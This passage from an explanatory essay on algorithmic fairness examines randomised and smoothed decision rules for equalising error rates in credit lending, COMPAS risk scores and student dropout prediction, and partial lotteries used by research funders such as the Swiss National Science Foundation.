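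The rules also fail equalised individual odds. A white applicant can never have a 97.2% chance of a loan, a black applicant can never have a 50% chance, and a Hispanic applicant's outcome is never decided by a random draw. In Fairlearn's hospital example, only some groups have patients whose predictions involve no randomness. The tool predicts readmission for 85% of the highest-scoring Hispanic patients and 16% of the lowest-scoring ones, and both figures lie between those for Asian and white patients. Fairlearn's user guide warns that in some settings it is unacceptable to give people a chance of a positive prediction regardless of their features.

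### Equal scores can carry different risks

People from different groups with the same score don't necessarily have the same risk of default, so comparing them by score can mislead. At a score of 30, for example, the credit rules give a Hispanic applicant a 100% chance of a loan, a black applicant a 97.2% chance, a white applicant a 50% chance and an Asian applicant no chance, but these applicants' risks of default may differ too.

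In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650 on VantageScore 4.0, a common credit score, 61% of black people, 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people fell delinquent on a debt over the next four years. They note that a 2007 Federal Reserve report, also the source of the 2003 credit data, found higher delinquency among black and Hispanic people than among white people with the same score.

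Blattner and Nelson did not find such a gap among mortgage applicants, and neither did a 2022 study by VantageScore's developer. The developer had no data on individuals' race and inferred it from their postcodes. When Bakker and colleagues repeated that analysis, they found that using postcodes was the main reason for the different result.

A group's higher delinquency rate at a given score also does not prove that the score favours that group. An earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* reports that black people and people from low-income families also get lower scores than others with the same later repayment record. Whether the score favours or harms these groups depends on whether one compares people with the same score or people with the same later repayment record.

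This is a good reason to test for flat chances, jumps and inversions only within groups, but the same difficulty can arise there. At a score of 650, 54% of people with parents in the poorest fifth by income later fell delinquent, compared with 43% of those with parents in the richest fifth. An audit by race would treat people from both backgrounds as having the same prospects. The tests therefore measure losses relative to what the score shows, and a different score might rank the same people differently.

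### Risk scores in court

A high COMPAS score counts against a defendant, so the defendant with the lower score loses from an inversion. Small and colleagues calculated fixed rules for four groups defined by race and sex. Under these rules, white men with scores from 24 up to 41 all have an 11.6% chance of being classed as high risk, although those at the top of the band are almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom.

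If two men in this band have different scores, there is about a 10% chance (0.116 × 0.884) that the lower-scored man gets the high-risk label and the other avoids it. Things look worse to a man with a score of 25 who gets the label, because any given man with a score of 40 had an 88.4% chance of avoiding it. Small and colleagues add that the public also has a complaint, because the rule usually labels the riskier man as low risk.

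The jumps are also uneven. Reaching 24 raises a white man's chance of the high-risk label by 11.6 points, while reaching 41 raises it by another 88.4 points, to certainty. Small and colleagues argue that small changes in a score should never have such large effects, since imprecise measurement or human error can cause those changes. They cite a prisoner named Rodriguez, who was wrongly denied parole because of an error in his COMPAS analysis. His case shows that errors in the inputs happen and can harm people, though it did not involve a random rule.

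Among the other groups, white women with scores from 7 up to 37 have a 4.8% chance of the high-risk label, black women with scores from 35 up to 58 have a 93% chance, and black men have a single threshold at 48. Equalised individual odds therefore fails here too, even though the fixed rules reduce Small and colleagues' measure of the gap in equalised odds from 0.148 to less than 0.0003.

### What the usual audits miss

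Most comparisons of fairness methods report accuracy and gaps between groups. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, went further and asked how seven methods change the order of people within each group. They trained neural networks on five datasets covering American incomes, COMPAS, Dutch occupations, law students and Portuguese school pupils. They then compared the scores before and after each method with Kendall's rank correlation:

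(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A value of 1 means the order is unchanged, and −1 means it is completely reversed. Some methods changed the order drastically. One method, which transforms the training data to remove information about group membership, scored 0.318 on the income data and only 0.002 among women, whose new order was almost unrelated to the old one. Another method scored −0.758 on the law students, so it reversed most pairs.

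Random label flipping got a correlation of 1 on every dataset because it changes only the final yes or no, while the correlation uses the underlying scores. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their footnotes. A person with a low score can gain a positive label while someone with a higher score in the same group goes without, and each run can affect different people. The area under the ROC curve also uses the underlying scores, and in their results it does not change under label flipping either.

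Calculating the correlation from chances of approval would not reveal inversions under fixed randomisation, because a higher score never lowers the chance of approval under that rule. An auditor would have to simulate the draws and count the inversions in the outcomes, or calculate the probability of an inversion directly.

Whether reordering people is a loss depends on how good the score is. Goethals and colleagues study rules that offer the best available trade-off between the two kinds of error, judged by people's true, unbiased prospects. They prove that these rules can always take the form of a separate threshold for each group if and only if the score ranks the members of each group correctly. If it does, reordering people within a group cannot improve that trade-off. If the score is biased within a group, some reordering could help, but random flips do not target the people whose scores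 are too low. The result does not show that thresholds can satisfy equalised odds, which usually requires randomisation.

Accuracy does register part of the cost of label flipping. It fell on all five datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| American incomes (Adult) | 80.6% | 77.0% |
| COMPAS | 75.8% | 68.3% |
| Dutch occupations | 81.2% | 75.4% |
| Law students | 90.3% | 87.9% |
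| Portuguese pupils | 75.9% | 72.8% |

These figures are only a rough guide to the losses from equalising error rates. On the income data, the share of people with a positive prediction fell from 24.7% to 15.1%, and Goethals and colleagues argue that accuracy figures are not comparable when methods select very different numbers of people. The reported gap in true positive rates also grew on all five datasets, although the method is supposed to remove it. They tested label flipping, so the results do not directly measure the losses from fixed randomisation.

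A recent benchmark recommends label flipping without checking what it does to individuals. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested fairness methods on models trained with artificial records, which imitate real data while protecting people's privacy. They rank equalised-odds post-processing, which flips labels, among the most reliable methods. They measure performance by accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the true positive rate. For fairness, they compare accuracy, true positive rates and rates of positive predictions between groups, and they say they did not consider individual fairness or even equalised odds in full. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and plotted the averages, which makes the group results more reliable but doesn't show whether the same person would get a different answer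 in another run.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) study software that predicts which students are likely to drop out. Colleges often buy such systems from vendors and cannot change the model, so adjusting its output may be their only way to make it fairer. McConvey and colleagues built a replica of a system used by a college in Ontario, with 168,550 student records, and tested six adjustments to its output. None of these used random label flipping or fixed randomisation, so the study provides no direct evidence about the losses those methods cause.

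It does show how misleading a narrow audit can be. Among students who succeeded, one method nearly closed the gap between women and men in the share predicted to succeed. It did so by predicting success for more students, including many who would go on to fail. Among students who did not complete their programme, the share predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. Since advisers contact only students predicted to fail, they would have missed more of those who needed help.

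McConvey and colleagues also counted how many predictions each method changed, which gave a better idea of its effects than the error gaps alone. One method changed about a third of the 42,138 test predictions, while others left some groups' results unchanged. An audit for inversions would have to check whether the students who gained a favourable prediction had lower scores than others in their group who lost one, which a count of changes does not show.

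None of these studies reports a lender, court or college using fixed randomisation to make real decisions fairer between groups. Researchers calculated the losses for credit and COMPAS by applying rules to past data, and no study here documents how people respond when they are refused under such a rule.

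## Making the chance of approval rise with the score

A lender that randomises decisions to equalise error rates can make the chance of approval rise with the score, so that an applicant near the top of the random band is much more likely to get a loan than one near the bottom. Small and colleagues call this preferential randomisation. Like fixed randomisation, which gives everyone in the band the same chance, it does not change the scoring model.

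Making the chance of approval rise with the score resolves the complaint about flat chances and removes the sudden jumps, with almost no effect on accuracy. But the lender can't do this by changing only the chances inside the old band. If people with higher scores are better prospects, the lender must either take certain approval away from some people above the band or give some people below it a chance of approval.

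### The shape of the curve

Small and colleagues set three conditions for the chance of approval within a group:

- it never falls as the score rises,
- it is 0 at the lower threshold t₁ and 1 at the upper threshold t₂,
- it never jumps.

They allow an exception when a threshold sits at the end of the score scale. A curve that begins at the bottom of the scale may begin above zero, because nobody can score lower, and a curve that ends at the top may end below 1. The lender needs this exception when a model gives only a yes or a no.

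Infinitely many curves meet these conditions. Small and colleagues narrow the choice by describing each curve with the same three numbers as a fixed rule: t₁, t₂ and p. Most of their curves have two pieces, which meet at the score

m = t₁ + (1 − p)(t₂ − t₁),

where the chance of approval is exactly p. If p is 0.5, the pieces meet halfway along the band. If p is 0.8, they meet a fifth of the way along, so the chance climbs quickly to 80% and then more slowly to 100%. With this joining point, the average height of the curve across the band is p, the same as the height of the flat line under fixed randomisation.

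The simplest curve consists of two straight lines. The chance of approval at score s is

- 0 if s is below t₁,
- [p / (1 − p)] × (s − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁) if s is at least t₁ but below m,
- 1 − [(1 − p) / p] × (t₂ − s) / (t₂ − t₁) if s is at least m but below t₂,
- 1 if s is t₂ or higher.

These formulas follow the derivation in the appendix. The lower line in the main text of Small and colleagues appears to contain a misprint, because it gives negative chances.

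For white applicants in the 2003 credit data, the linear curve runs from a score of 9.5 to 52 with p = 0.348, and the two lines meet at 37.2. Each additional point of score raises the chance of a loan by about 1.3 percentage points between 9.5 and 37.2, and by 4.4 percentage points from there until the chance reaches 100% at 52.

The steeper of the two lines determines the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the chance of approval per point of score:

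L = [the larger of p / (1 − p) and (1 − p) / p] / (t₂ − t₁).

For white applicants this gives (0.652 / 0.348) / 42.5 = 0.044, which matches the figure Small and colleagues report. Any curve that rises from 0 to 1 between t₁ and t₂ has a constant of at least 1 / (t₂ − t₁), and the linear curve reaches this minimum only when p is one half. As p approaches 0 or 1, one of its lines becomes almost vertical.

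The other three curves are smoother. The quadratic curve starts flat at t₁, steepens until the joining point and levels off towards t₂. The cubic curve is flat at both thresholds and at the joining point, so it rises in two S-shaped steps. The fourth-order curve is a single polynomial with no joining point. It works only for p between 0.4 and 0.6, because outside that range the chance of approval decreases as the score rises in part of the band.

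The next table shows the largest increase in the chance of a loan per point of score, in percentage points, for the three groups in the credit data that have a random band.

| Curve | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed randomisation | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Linear | 4.4 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| Quadratic | 4.6 | 41.6 | 11.5 |
| Cubic | 9.1 | 33.8 | 26.5 |
| Fourth-order | 2.7 | 9.2 | 6.4 |

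If the constant is finite but large, the chance of approval can still rise steeply with the score. Under the quadratic curve, the chance for black applicants climbs from 0 at a score of 20 to 93% at the joining point, about 24.5. An applicant one point below the joining point has a 56% chance. Small and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees only that the constant is finite, so the lender has to decide how steep a curve it will accept.

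### Why accuracy barely changes

In both of Small and colleagues' case studies, on credit and on COMPAS, the curves are almost exactly as accurate as the fixed rules. For white loan applicants, 82.42% of decisions are right under the fixed rule and between 82.43% and 82.44% under the curves. The largest change in accuracy for any group in either study is 0.025 percentage points. The gap in equalised odds stays below 0.00025 throughout.

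This follows from arithmetic. If a share b of a group would repay, then

accuracy = b × (true positive rate) + (1 − b) × (1 − false positive rate).

The lender cannot change b by choosing a different rule, and equalised odds fixes the other two numbers. Every rule that reaches the target therefore has the same accuracy, however it treats particular people. In group A of the five-band example, where half would repay, accuracy is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 70% for any such rule. Accuracies in the case studies differ very slightly because each fitted rule misses the target by a slightly different amount.

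The same reasoning applies to the lender's profit, if all bad loans cost the same amount and all good loans earn the same amount. Hardt and colleagues' formula for the expected loss depends only on the two error rates. The share of approved applicants who repay is also the same under every rule that reaches the target.

Small and colleagues argue that fixed randomisation is bad for lenders too, because it ignores what the score shows about people inside the band. But equalised odds does not let the lender use that information to make fewer mistakes, because the group's error rates would then differ from those of other groups. They also argue that rising curves protect the public better in the COMPAS case, since riskier defendants become more likely to be labelled high risk. At the same true positive rate, however, the court labels the same number of future reoffenders as high risk either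 way. The case for a rising curve therefore depends on what it does for individuals.

### Why the band has to change

Suppose the lender keeps the fixed rule's band and its value of p but replaces the flat line with a rising one. For white applicants, whose fixed band runs from 25 to 50 with p = 0.5, the linear formula would raise the chance of approval in a straight line from 0% at a score of 25 to 100% at 50. The average chance of approval across these scores would still be 50%, but error rates are averages over people, so they depend on how many repayers and defaulters have each score.

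Keeping the curve's average height the same preserves both error rates if repayers and defaulters are each spread evenly across the band. But then the share who would repay is the same at every score in the band, so there is no reason to favour higher scores. In any realistic case, the lender has to search for new values of t₁, t₂ and p that bring the error rates back to the target, as Small and colleagues do for each curve.

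If people become steadily more likely to repay as their scores rise, the new band can never lie entirely inside the old one. Let f₁(s) be the share of repayers who have score s, and f₀(s) the share of defaulters who do. The assumption means that f₁(s)/f₀(s) rises with s. Suppose a new rule has the same false positive rate as the fixed rule. It still refuses everyone below t₁ and approves everyone at t₂ or above, but lets the chance of approval rise in between.

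The new chance cannot be above p throughout the band, or below p throughout, because the false positive rate would change. So it starts below p and crosses it at some score c. Compared with the fixed rule, the lender takes approvals away from people below c and gives approvals to people above c. The defaulters who gain and lose balance out. But there are more repayers per defaulter above c than below it, so more repayers gain than lose. In symbols, summing over the scores in the band,

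change in true positive rate = Σ (new chance − p) × f₁(s) > [f₁(c)/f₀(c)] × Σ (new chance − p) × f₀(s) = 0.

The new rule approves more repayers without approving more defaulters. This breaks equalised odds, because the other groups are still at the old target. The lender therefore has to make additional mistakes outside the old band, by giving some people below t₁ a chance of approval, taking guaranteed approval away from some people at or above t₂, or both.

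The refitted bands in both case studies are consistent with this. Small and colleagues fitted four curves for each of six groups, and all 24 bands extend beyond the corresponding fixed band on at least one side. The new band can still be narrower. For black loan applicants, for example, the fixed band runs from 23.5 to 85, while the linear curve's band runs from 20.5 to 42.5.

### Two ways to change the five-band example

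In group A, fixed randomisation gives bands 2 to 4 a one-third chance of a loan. Suppose the lender gave band 4 a 60% chance, band 3 a 40% chance and band 2 a 15% chance instead, and left bands 1 and 5 as they were. On average it would still approve 100 defaulters, but it would approve 330 repayers instead of 300. Group A's true positive rate would be 0.66, but the lender can reach only 0.60 in group B at the same false positive rate.

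The table shows two rules that meet the target of 0.60 and 0.20 again. One gives band 1 a chance of a loan, and the other means that band 5 is no longer certain to be approved. The last four rows report the earlier measures of what happens to individuals.

| | Fixed randomisation | Band 1 gains a chance | Band 5 loses certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in band 5 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Chance in band 4 | 33.3% | 40% | 55.2% |
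| Chance in band 3 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 28.5% |
| Chance in band 2 | 33.3% | 10% | 28.5% |
| Chance in band 1 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Largest gap in repayment rates among people with the same chance | 43 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| Largest jump between neighbouring bands | 67 points | 60 points | 35 points |
| People whose outcome depends on a draw | 450 | 750 | 700 |
| Average number of inversions | 14,900 | 16,500 | 14,400 |

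Each of the new rules gives two bands the same chance of approval, so neither is strictly monotone. By changing the numbers slightly, the lender could give every band a different chance and still reach the target, for example with chances of 100%, 37.4%, 32.4%, 12% and 8%.

Both new rules greatly reduce the flat-chance problem, but they leave some people worse off. If band 1 gains a chance of approval, the lender makes 30 loans on average to people in that band, and 25 of those borrowers default. If band 5 loses the certainty of approval it had under fixed randomisation, 25 of its 250 members go without a loan, and about 22 of those would have repaid. The people who gain are mostly in band 4, whose repayers receive about 8 more loans under one rule and 27 more under the other.

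Inversions hardly decline, and under one of the rules they become more common. The chances of approval are in a better order, but the lender decides more cases at random, including those of 300 people in the lowest band. Every rule that reaches the target makes the same number of mistakes, so with a separate draw for each applicant, the average number of pairs in which the lender refuses a repayer and approves a defaulter is always 200 × 100 = 20,000. A rising curve changes which people are in those pairs and how far apart their scores are.

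### The same rule as a random threshold

Any rising curve is equivalent to drawing a threshold at random and approving the applicant if their score reaches it. The probability that the threshold is at or below s equals the chance of approval at s. Fixed randomisation is the case with only two possible thresholds. For the linear curve, the threshold falls between t₁ and m with probability p and between m and t₂ with probability 1 − p, with every value inside each range equally likely.

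For example, the rule that gives band 1 a 10% chance is the same as setting the threshold at band 1 with probability 10%, at band 3 with probability 16.7%, at band 4 with probability 13.3% and at band 5 with probability 60%. The group's true positive rate is the average of the rates at those thresholds:

0.10 × 1.00 + 0.167 × 0.82 + 0.133 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.60.

The ROC curve also shows why the band has to change. Fixed randomisation mixes two thresholds, so it reaches a point on the straight line between their points on the curve. Making the chance of approval rise with the score also mixes in thresholds between those two, whose points lie above the line because the ROC curve bulges upwards. To come back down to the target, the lender has to include more extreme thresholds, such as one so low that everybody passes.

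Adding random noise to each score and then applying an ordinary threshold has the same effect as randomising the threshold, since only the difference between score and threshold matters. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) examines such noise when the number of people selected stays the same. More noise makes the selected group worse overall, in that the share whose true value exceeds any given level never goes up. Much as in the argument about the band, more noise flattens the curve, which moves approvals from people above some crossing point to people below it.

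A lender could therefore meet equalised odds by adding noise to the better-predicted group's scores until they sort people as badly as the other group's scores do. With bell-shaped noise, the chance of approval would rise smoothly with the score, but even the lowest scorers would have some chance of a loan and nobody would be certain of one.

The equivalence holds for each person's chance of approval, whether the lender draws a new threshold for each applicant or one for the whole group. A single draw would prevent all inversions within the group, because everyone would face the same threshold.

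### Credit scores under rising curves

The applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 no longer have the same chance of a loan. The table gives the chances for white applicants at several scores, calculated from the thresholds that Small and colleagues list.

| Score | Fixed randomisation | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0% | 7% | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 25 | 50% | 19% | 17% | 19% | 19% |
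| 49.5 | 50% | 89% | 81% | 100% | 81% |
| 50 | 100% | 91% | 81% | 100% | 82% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 99% |

The applicant who scored 49.5 is now at least four times as likely to get a loan as the one who scored 25. Small and colleagues report a ratio between 2.6 and 5.25, depending on the curve, although the thresholds they list give a range of about 4.3 to 5.4. Under the linear curve, the probability that the lender approves the lower-scored applicant and refuses the higher-scored one falls from 25% to about 2%.

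Other applicants do worse than before. The quadratic curve for white applicants runs from 11 to 78.5, with p = 0.61. At scores above the joining point, the chance is

1 − [(1 − p) / p²] × [(t₂ − s) / (t₂ − t₁)]².

For an applicant with a score of 50, this gives a chance of approval of 1 − 1.048 × (28.5 / 67.5)², or about 81%. Under the fixed rule, that applicant was certain of approval. Now only people who score 78.5 or more are certain, so the draw extends nearly 30 points further up the scale.

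The cubic curve guarantees a loan to everyone with a score of 49.5 or more, but its random band extends down to a score of 1.5. An applicant with a score of 15 has an 8% chance, although the fixed rule would always have refused them. For applicants with a score of 25, the chance falls from 50% to less than 20% under all four curves. The lower chance reflects their higher risk of default, but it also applies to those who would have repaid.

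For black applicants, the linear curve ends the random refusals at high scores. Anyone with a score of at least 42.5 gets a loan, whereas the fixed rule refused 2.8% of people with scores up to 85. Some of this improvement may come from the choice of band rather than the rising chance.

Making the chance of approval rise with the score does little to reduce differences between groups at the same score. Under the linear curves, a Hispanic applicant with a score of 30 is still certain of approval, a black applicant has an 88% chance, a white applicant has a 26% chance and an Asian applicant has none.

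### Risk scores under rising curves

In the COMPAS data, a higher score raises the chance of the high-risk label. The fixed rule gave all white men with scores from 24 up to 41 an 11.6% chance of the label. Under the linear curve, which runs from 20 to 43, a man with a score of 25 has a 5% chance and a man with a score of 40 has a 46% chance, so defendants near the top of the fixed rule's range are worse off. The probability that only the lower-scored of the two gets the label falls from about 10% to about 3%. A man with a score of 41, whom the fixed rule always labelled high risk, now has a 36% chance of avoiding the label.

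The change is more striking for white women. Under the fixed rule, a woman with a score as low as 7 had a 4.8% chance of the high-risk label. The linear curve starts at 27, so women below that score never get the label. In exchange, women with scores from 37 up to 42 are no longer certain to get it. The range of scores in which the label is random is half as wide as before.

Small and colleagues point out that COMPAS scores rank defendants' risk correctly for most values but not for all. Where the ranking is wrong, a rising curve can give a less risky person a higher chance of the high-risk label than a riskier one. Fixed randomisation gives both the same chance if they are inside its band. How much a person gains from a rising curve therefore depends on how reliable the score is within the band, as well as how well it sorts the whole group.

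Small and colleagues also expect the curves to give people a reason to improve their scores. Under the fixed rule, an extra point helps a white applicant only if it takes them past 25 or 50, while under the linear curve every extra point between 9.5 and 52 raises the chance of a loan. This is plausible, but they did not test how people would respond. A person just below 50 also has a weaker incentive than under the fixed rule, because a half-point gain no longer raises their chance from 50% to 100%.

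These results come from two datasets, and Small and colleagues report no test on people whose records they did not use to fit the rules. The very small gaps in equalised odds show that the researchers can fit the curves closely to known data. The gaps would probably be larger for new applicants, under both fixed and rising rules.

### The group that keeps a hard threshold

One group in each study keeps a single threshold instead of getting a curve. The chance of a loan for Hispanic applicants, and of a high-risk label for black men in the COMPAS data, still jumps from 0 to 100% at that threshold.

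Both sets of rules fail equalised individual odds, as the fixed rules did. This is Small and colleagues' test that every chance of approval available in one group should be available in every other. The curves in three of the groups pass through every value from 0 to 100%, but the group with a single threshold has none of the values in between. Small and colleagues conclude that the curves satisfy the test, which is true only among the three groups that have them.

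The lender cannot fix this by giving the remaining group its own approval curve. That group has the lowest ROC curve at the target, and the target lies on it. A random threshold averages several points on the ROC curve, and where the curve bulges upwards, the average falls below it. Any random rule would therefore put the group below the target. To give everyone a chance of approval that rises with their score, the lender would have to choose a worse target and make more mistakes in every group.

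The group whose scores are least informative around the target therefore gets the hard threshold. A small error in the score can decide whether these applicants are approved, while in better-predicted groups the chance of approval rises more gradually with the score. Benítez-Peña and colleagues write that adding smoothness constraints to group thresholds can bring them partly into line with individual fairness. In both case studies the improvement is only partial, because it does not reach the group that sets the target for everyone else.

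### When smoothing does cost accuracy

Zuo and Khalili start from the distribution of random thresholds instead of choosing a formula for the curve. In their model, people raise their scores to reach the threshold if doing so is worthwhile. If people find it worthwhile to gain up to C points, the chance of approval at a starting score s is the probability that the threshold is at or below s + C. This shifts the curve C points to the left without changing its shape.

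The chance of approval rises with the score at a rate equal to the probability density of the threshold at that score, meaning the probability per point of score. Capping the density therefore limits how quickly the chance can rise. Zuo and Khalili measure similarity by people's features, so they also account for how quickly the score changes with those features. If a one-unit difference in features changes the score by at most k points, a density of no more than M/k ensures that the chances of approval for two people one unit apart differ by at most M.

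They also consider the cost of improving a score. With a single known threshold, someone just within reach of it incurs almost the highest cost that would be worthwhile, while someone just out of reach makes no effort and incurs none. Drawing the threshold at random from a range makes the expected cost change gradually too. The model assumes that people learn which threshold the lender has drawn before they decide whether to improve their scores.

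Zuo and Khalili find the best distribution by dividing the possible thresholds into equal intervals and choosing a density for each. The expected error rate is a weighted sum of these densities, so a linear program can minimise it under the cap. They tested the method on 5,000 artificial applicants generated from the 2003 credit distributions for black and white people, and on 18,692 records of American law students, used to predict who would pass the bar exam.

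| Data | Rule | F1 score | Largest difference in chance per unit of difference between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Best single threshold | 0.986 | 4.421 |
| Credit | Density capped at 0.5 | 0.986 | 0.500 |
| Credit | Density capped at 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.100 |
| Law students | Best single threshold | 0.680 | 3.164 |
| Law students | Density capped at 1 | 0.587 | 0.561 |
| Law students | Density capped at 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.175 |

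The loss is small for credit and large for the law students, partly because the scores are on different scales. A cap of 0.1 per point forces the credit threshold to vary over at least 10 points. The law students' score is a predicted grade average measured in standard deviations, so a cap of 0.3 forces their threshold to vary over at least 3.3 standard deviations. That range is so wide that the random draw decides the outcome for a large share of the students.

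These losses are consistent with the finding that accuracy barely changes under preferential randomisation, because the two comparisons have different baselines. Zuo and Khalili compare a random threshold with the best single threshold, which lies on the ROC curve. Small and colleagues compare two random rules that are both already less accurate because they meet equalised odds. A lender that already randomises to equalise error rates can therefore make the chance of approval rise more smoothly with the score without losing further accuracy, whereas a lender with no other reason to randomise would lose some.

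A smoother curve doesn't equalise groups on its own. Among the law students, the gap between racial groups in true or false positive rates, whichever was larger, was 0.362 with a single threshold, 0.433 under a cap of 1 and 0.309 under a cap of 0.3. Zuo and Khalili therefore add a limit on the difference in approval rates between groups. On the credit data, fixed and random thresholds both left a gap in approval rates of about 11 percentage points, but the F1 score was 0.857 with one fixed threshold per group and 0.818 with random ones. Smoothing reduced accuracy here even with a fairness requirement, because equal approval rates do not fix the true and false positive rates, so accuracy can still fall.

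Zuo and Khalili say slight changes to the linear program would let it enforce equalised odds instead, but they do not test this. The true and false positive rates are weighted sums of the same densities, so the lender could require both to equal the target. Every solution would then have the same accuracy, and the lender could use the program to find the flattest curve. Small and colleagues leave the choice between curves to future work, and suggest other criteria, such as putting similar numbers of people from each group through a draw. The program would have no solution for the group whose own ROC curve sets the target, whatever the cap on the density, unless the lender accepted a worse target for everyone.

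## Lotteries for a fixed number of places

A lender can approve everyone who passes its rule, but a research funder or a medical school has money or places for a limited number of applicants. If either chooses k of n applicants, their chances of being chosen must add up to k, so one applicant's chance can rise only if someone else's falls.

A fixed number of places also makes inversions harder to avoid. A lender can prevent them by drawing one random threshold for a whole group, as long as the number of people who pass can vary. With k places and no tied scores, the only way to avoid an inversion is to select the k highest scorers. Any lottery that can select someone else will sometimes refuse an applicant and give the place to a person with a lower score.

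### Drawing lots between near-ties

Many research funders use a three-tier lottery. They fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest, with equal chances. The chance of success is therefore 0, p or 1, as under fixed randomisation, but the purpose is to stop panels from spending hours on differences too small for reviewers to judge. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies research funding, argues that a lottery lets panel members "agree to disagree" about such cases. But after simulations and trials, the unit concludes in *A year in metascience* (2025) that there is not enough evidence to call the approach highly effective.

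Some funders have no top tier and draw lots among all proposals that meet a minimum standard. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) traces peer-review lotteries back to New Zealand's Health Research Council, which began using them in 2013. The Volkswagen Foundation acknowledges that the lot is "blind to quality", so it checks quality before drawing. After that check, an outstanding proposal has the same chance as one that barely passed.

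The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) tries to limit the draw to proposals that its reviewers cannot tell apart. It tested lotteries in a fellowship scheme from 2018 to 2020 and then extended them to all its schemes, as Research Professional News reported. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe the method:

- Panel members score each proposal, and a statistical model estimates its quality, allowing for the fact that some members are stricter than others.
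- The model calculates an expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that the other proposal is at least as good.
- The funder draws a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
- For each proposal, the model also gives a range that has a 50% probability of containing the true rank. Proposals whose range includes the line enter the draw, unless there is enough money for all of them.

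Heyard and colleagues applied this method to real votes from February 2020. The medicine panel had discussed 14 fellowship proposals and could fund seven. Under the method, it would fund the best five, reject the worst five and choose two of the remaining four by lottery. In biology, the social sciences and the humanities, the funding line fell in a clear gap between proposals, so there would be no lottery.

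The 50% range was, in their words, "a political choice" to keep the draws small. A 90% range would put more proposals into the draw, so the number of applicants who face one depends on this choice as well as on the statistics.

CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), commissioned by the SNSF, found that an average of 6% of submitted proposals entered the draw. Some panel members thought the share was 25% to 33%. One complained that when six or seven proposals overlap, there is a big difference between the better half and the worse half. The loan applicant with a score of 49.5 could make the same complaint about flat chances. The evaluation also compared the method with a ranking by average score. In that comparison, 8.2% of proposals entered the draw. Ranking by average score would have divided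 these into 3.3% funded outright, 3.7% rejected and 1.2% still in a draw.

How much this matters depends on how informative the scores are. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing them by average score would have yielded papers with more later citations than a lottery would. But Wang's lottery included every rejected paper, so the result is not evidence against lotteries limited to papers with nearly equal scores. Scores are much less reliable near the cutoff. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers.

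### What one review point can change

A three-tier lottery has the same jumps as fixed randomisation. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, give an example with eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal is certain to get an award, and the next two each have a 50% chance of getting the other award. If one reviewer gives the fourth proposal an extra point, it joins the draw. Its chance jumps from 0 to 33%, and the chances of the other two in the draw fall from 50% to 33%.

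They then tried every possible one-point change to a single review in each dataset of real review scores, and recorded the largest resulting change in any applicant's chance of winning. The table shows the results when 10% of applicants can win, for the Swiss rule and for MERIT, a newer design explained below.

| Reviews | Swiss rule | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 53 points | 31 points |
| NeurIPS 2024, another machine-learning conference | 63 points | 32 points |
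| SNSF | 92 points | 47 points |

These are the worst cases in each dataset, and a typical change would matter less. Neither conference used such a lottery, but Goldberg and colleagues simulated one to assign talks among papers the conferences had already accepted. They measured uncertainty by leaving out one reviewer at a time instead of using the SNSF's own model. The SNSF also funds far more than 10% of proposals. When a third of applicants could win, the largest jump in the SNSF data under the Swiss rule was 52 points.

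### The Clipped Linear Lottery

To remove the jumps, Goldberg and colleagues propose the Clipped Linear Lottery, in which the chance of selection rises in a straight line with the score. It has the same aim as preferential randomisation, but the chances must also add up to the number of places. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the funder

- multiplies every score by a slope w,
- adds the same number b to every result (b is usually negative),
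- replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1,
- chooses b so that the resulting chances add up to k.

In symbols, the chance for an applicant with score uᵢ is

pᵢ = min{1, max{0, w × uᵢ + b}}, with p₁ + … + pₙ = k.

Their example has four applicants, two places, a slope of 2 and b = −0.6. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 would fit it. Doubling them and subtracting 0.6 gives −0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping these to between 0 and 1 gives chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, which add up to 2, the number of places. The next table also shows results for other slopes.

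| Score | Slope 1 | Slope 2 | Slope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Average loss in total score | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0 |

The last row compares the total score of the people selected with 1.6, the total for the two highest scorers. All four applicants face a draw when the slope is 1, and none do when it is 4.

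Suppose the applicant with a score of 0.4 improves to 0.5. With a slope of 2, b falls to −0.7, and the chances become 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The improvement raises that applicant's chance by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of the applicant with a score of 0.7 by the same amount.

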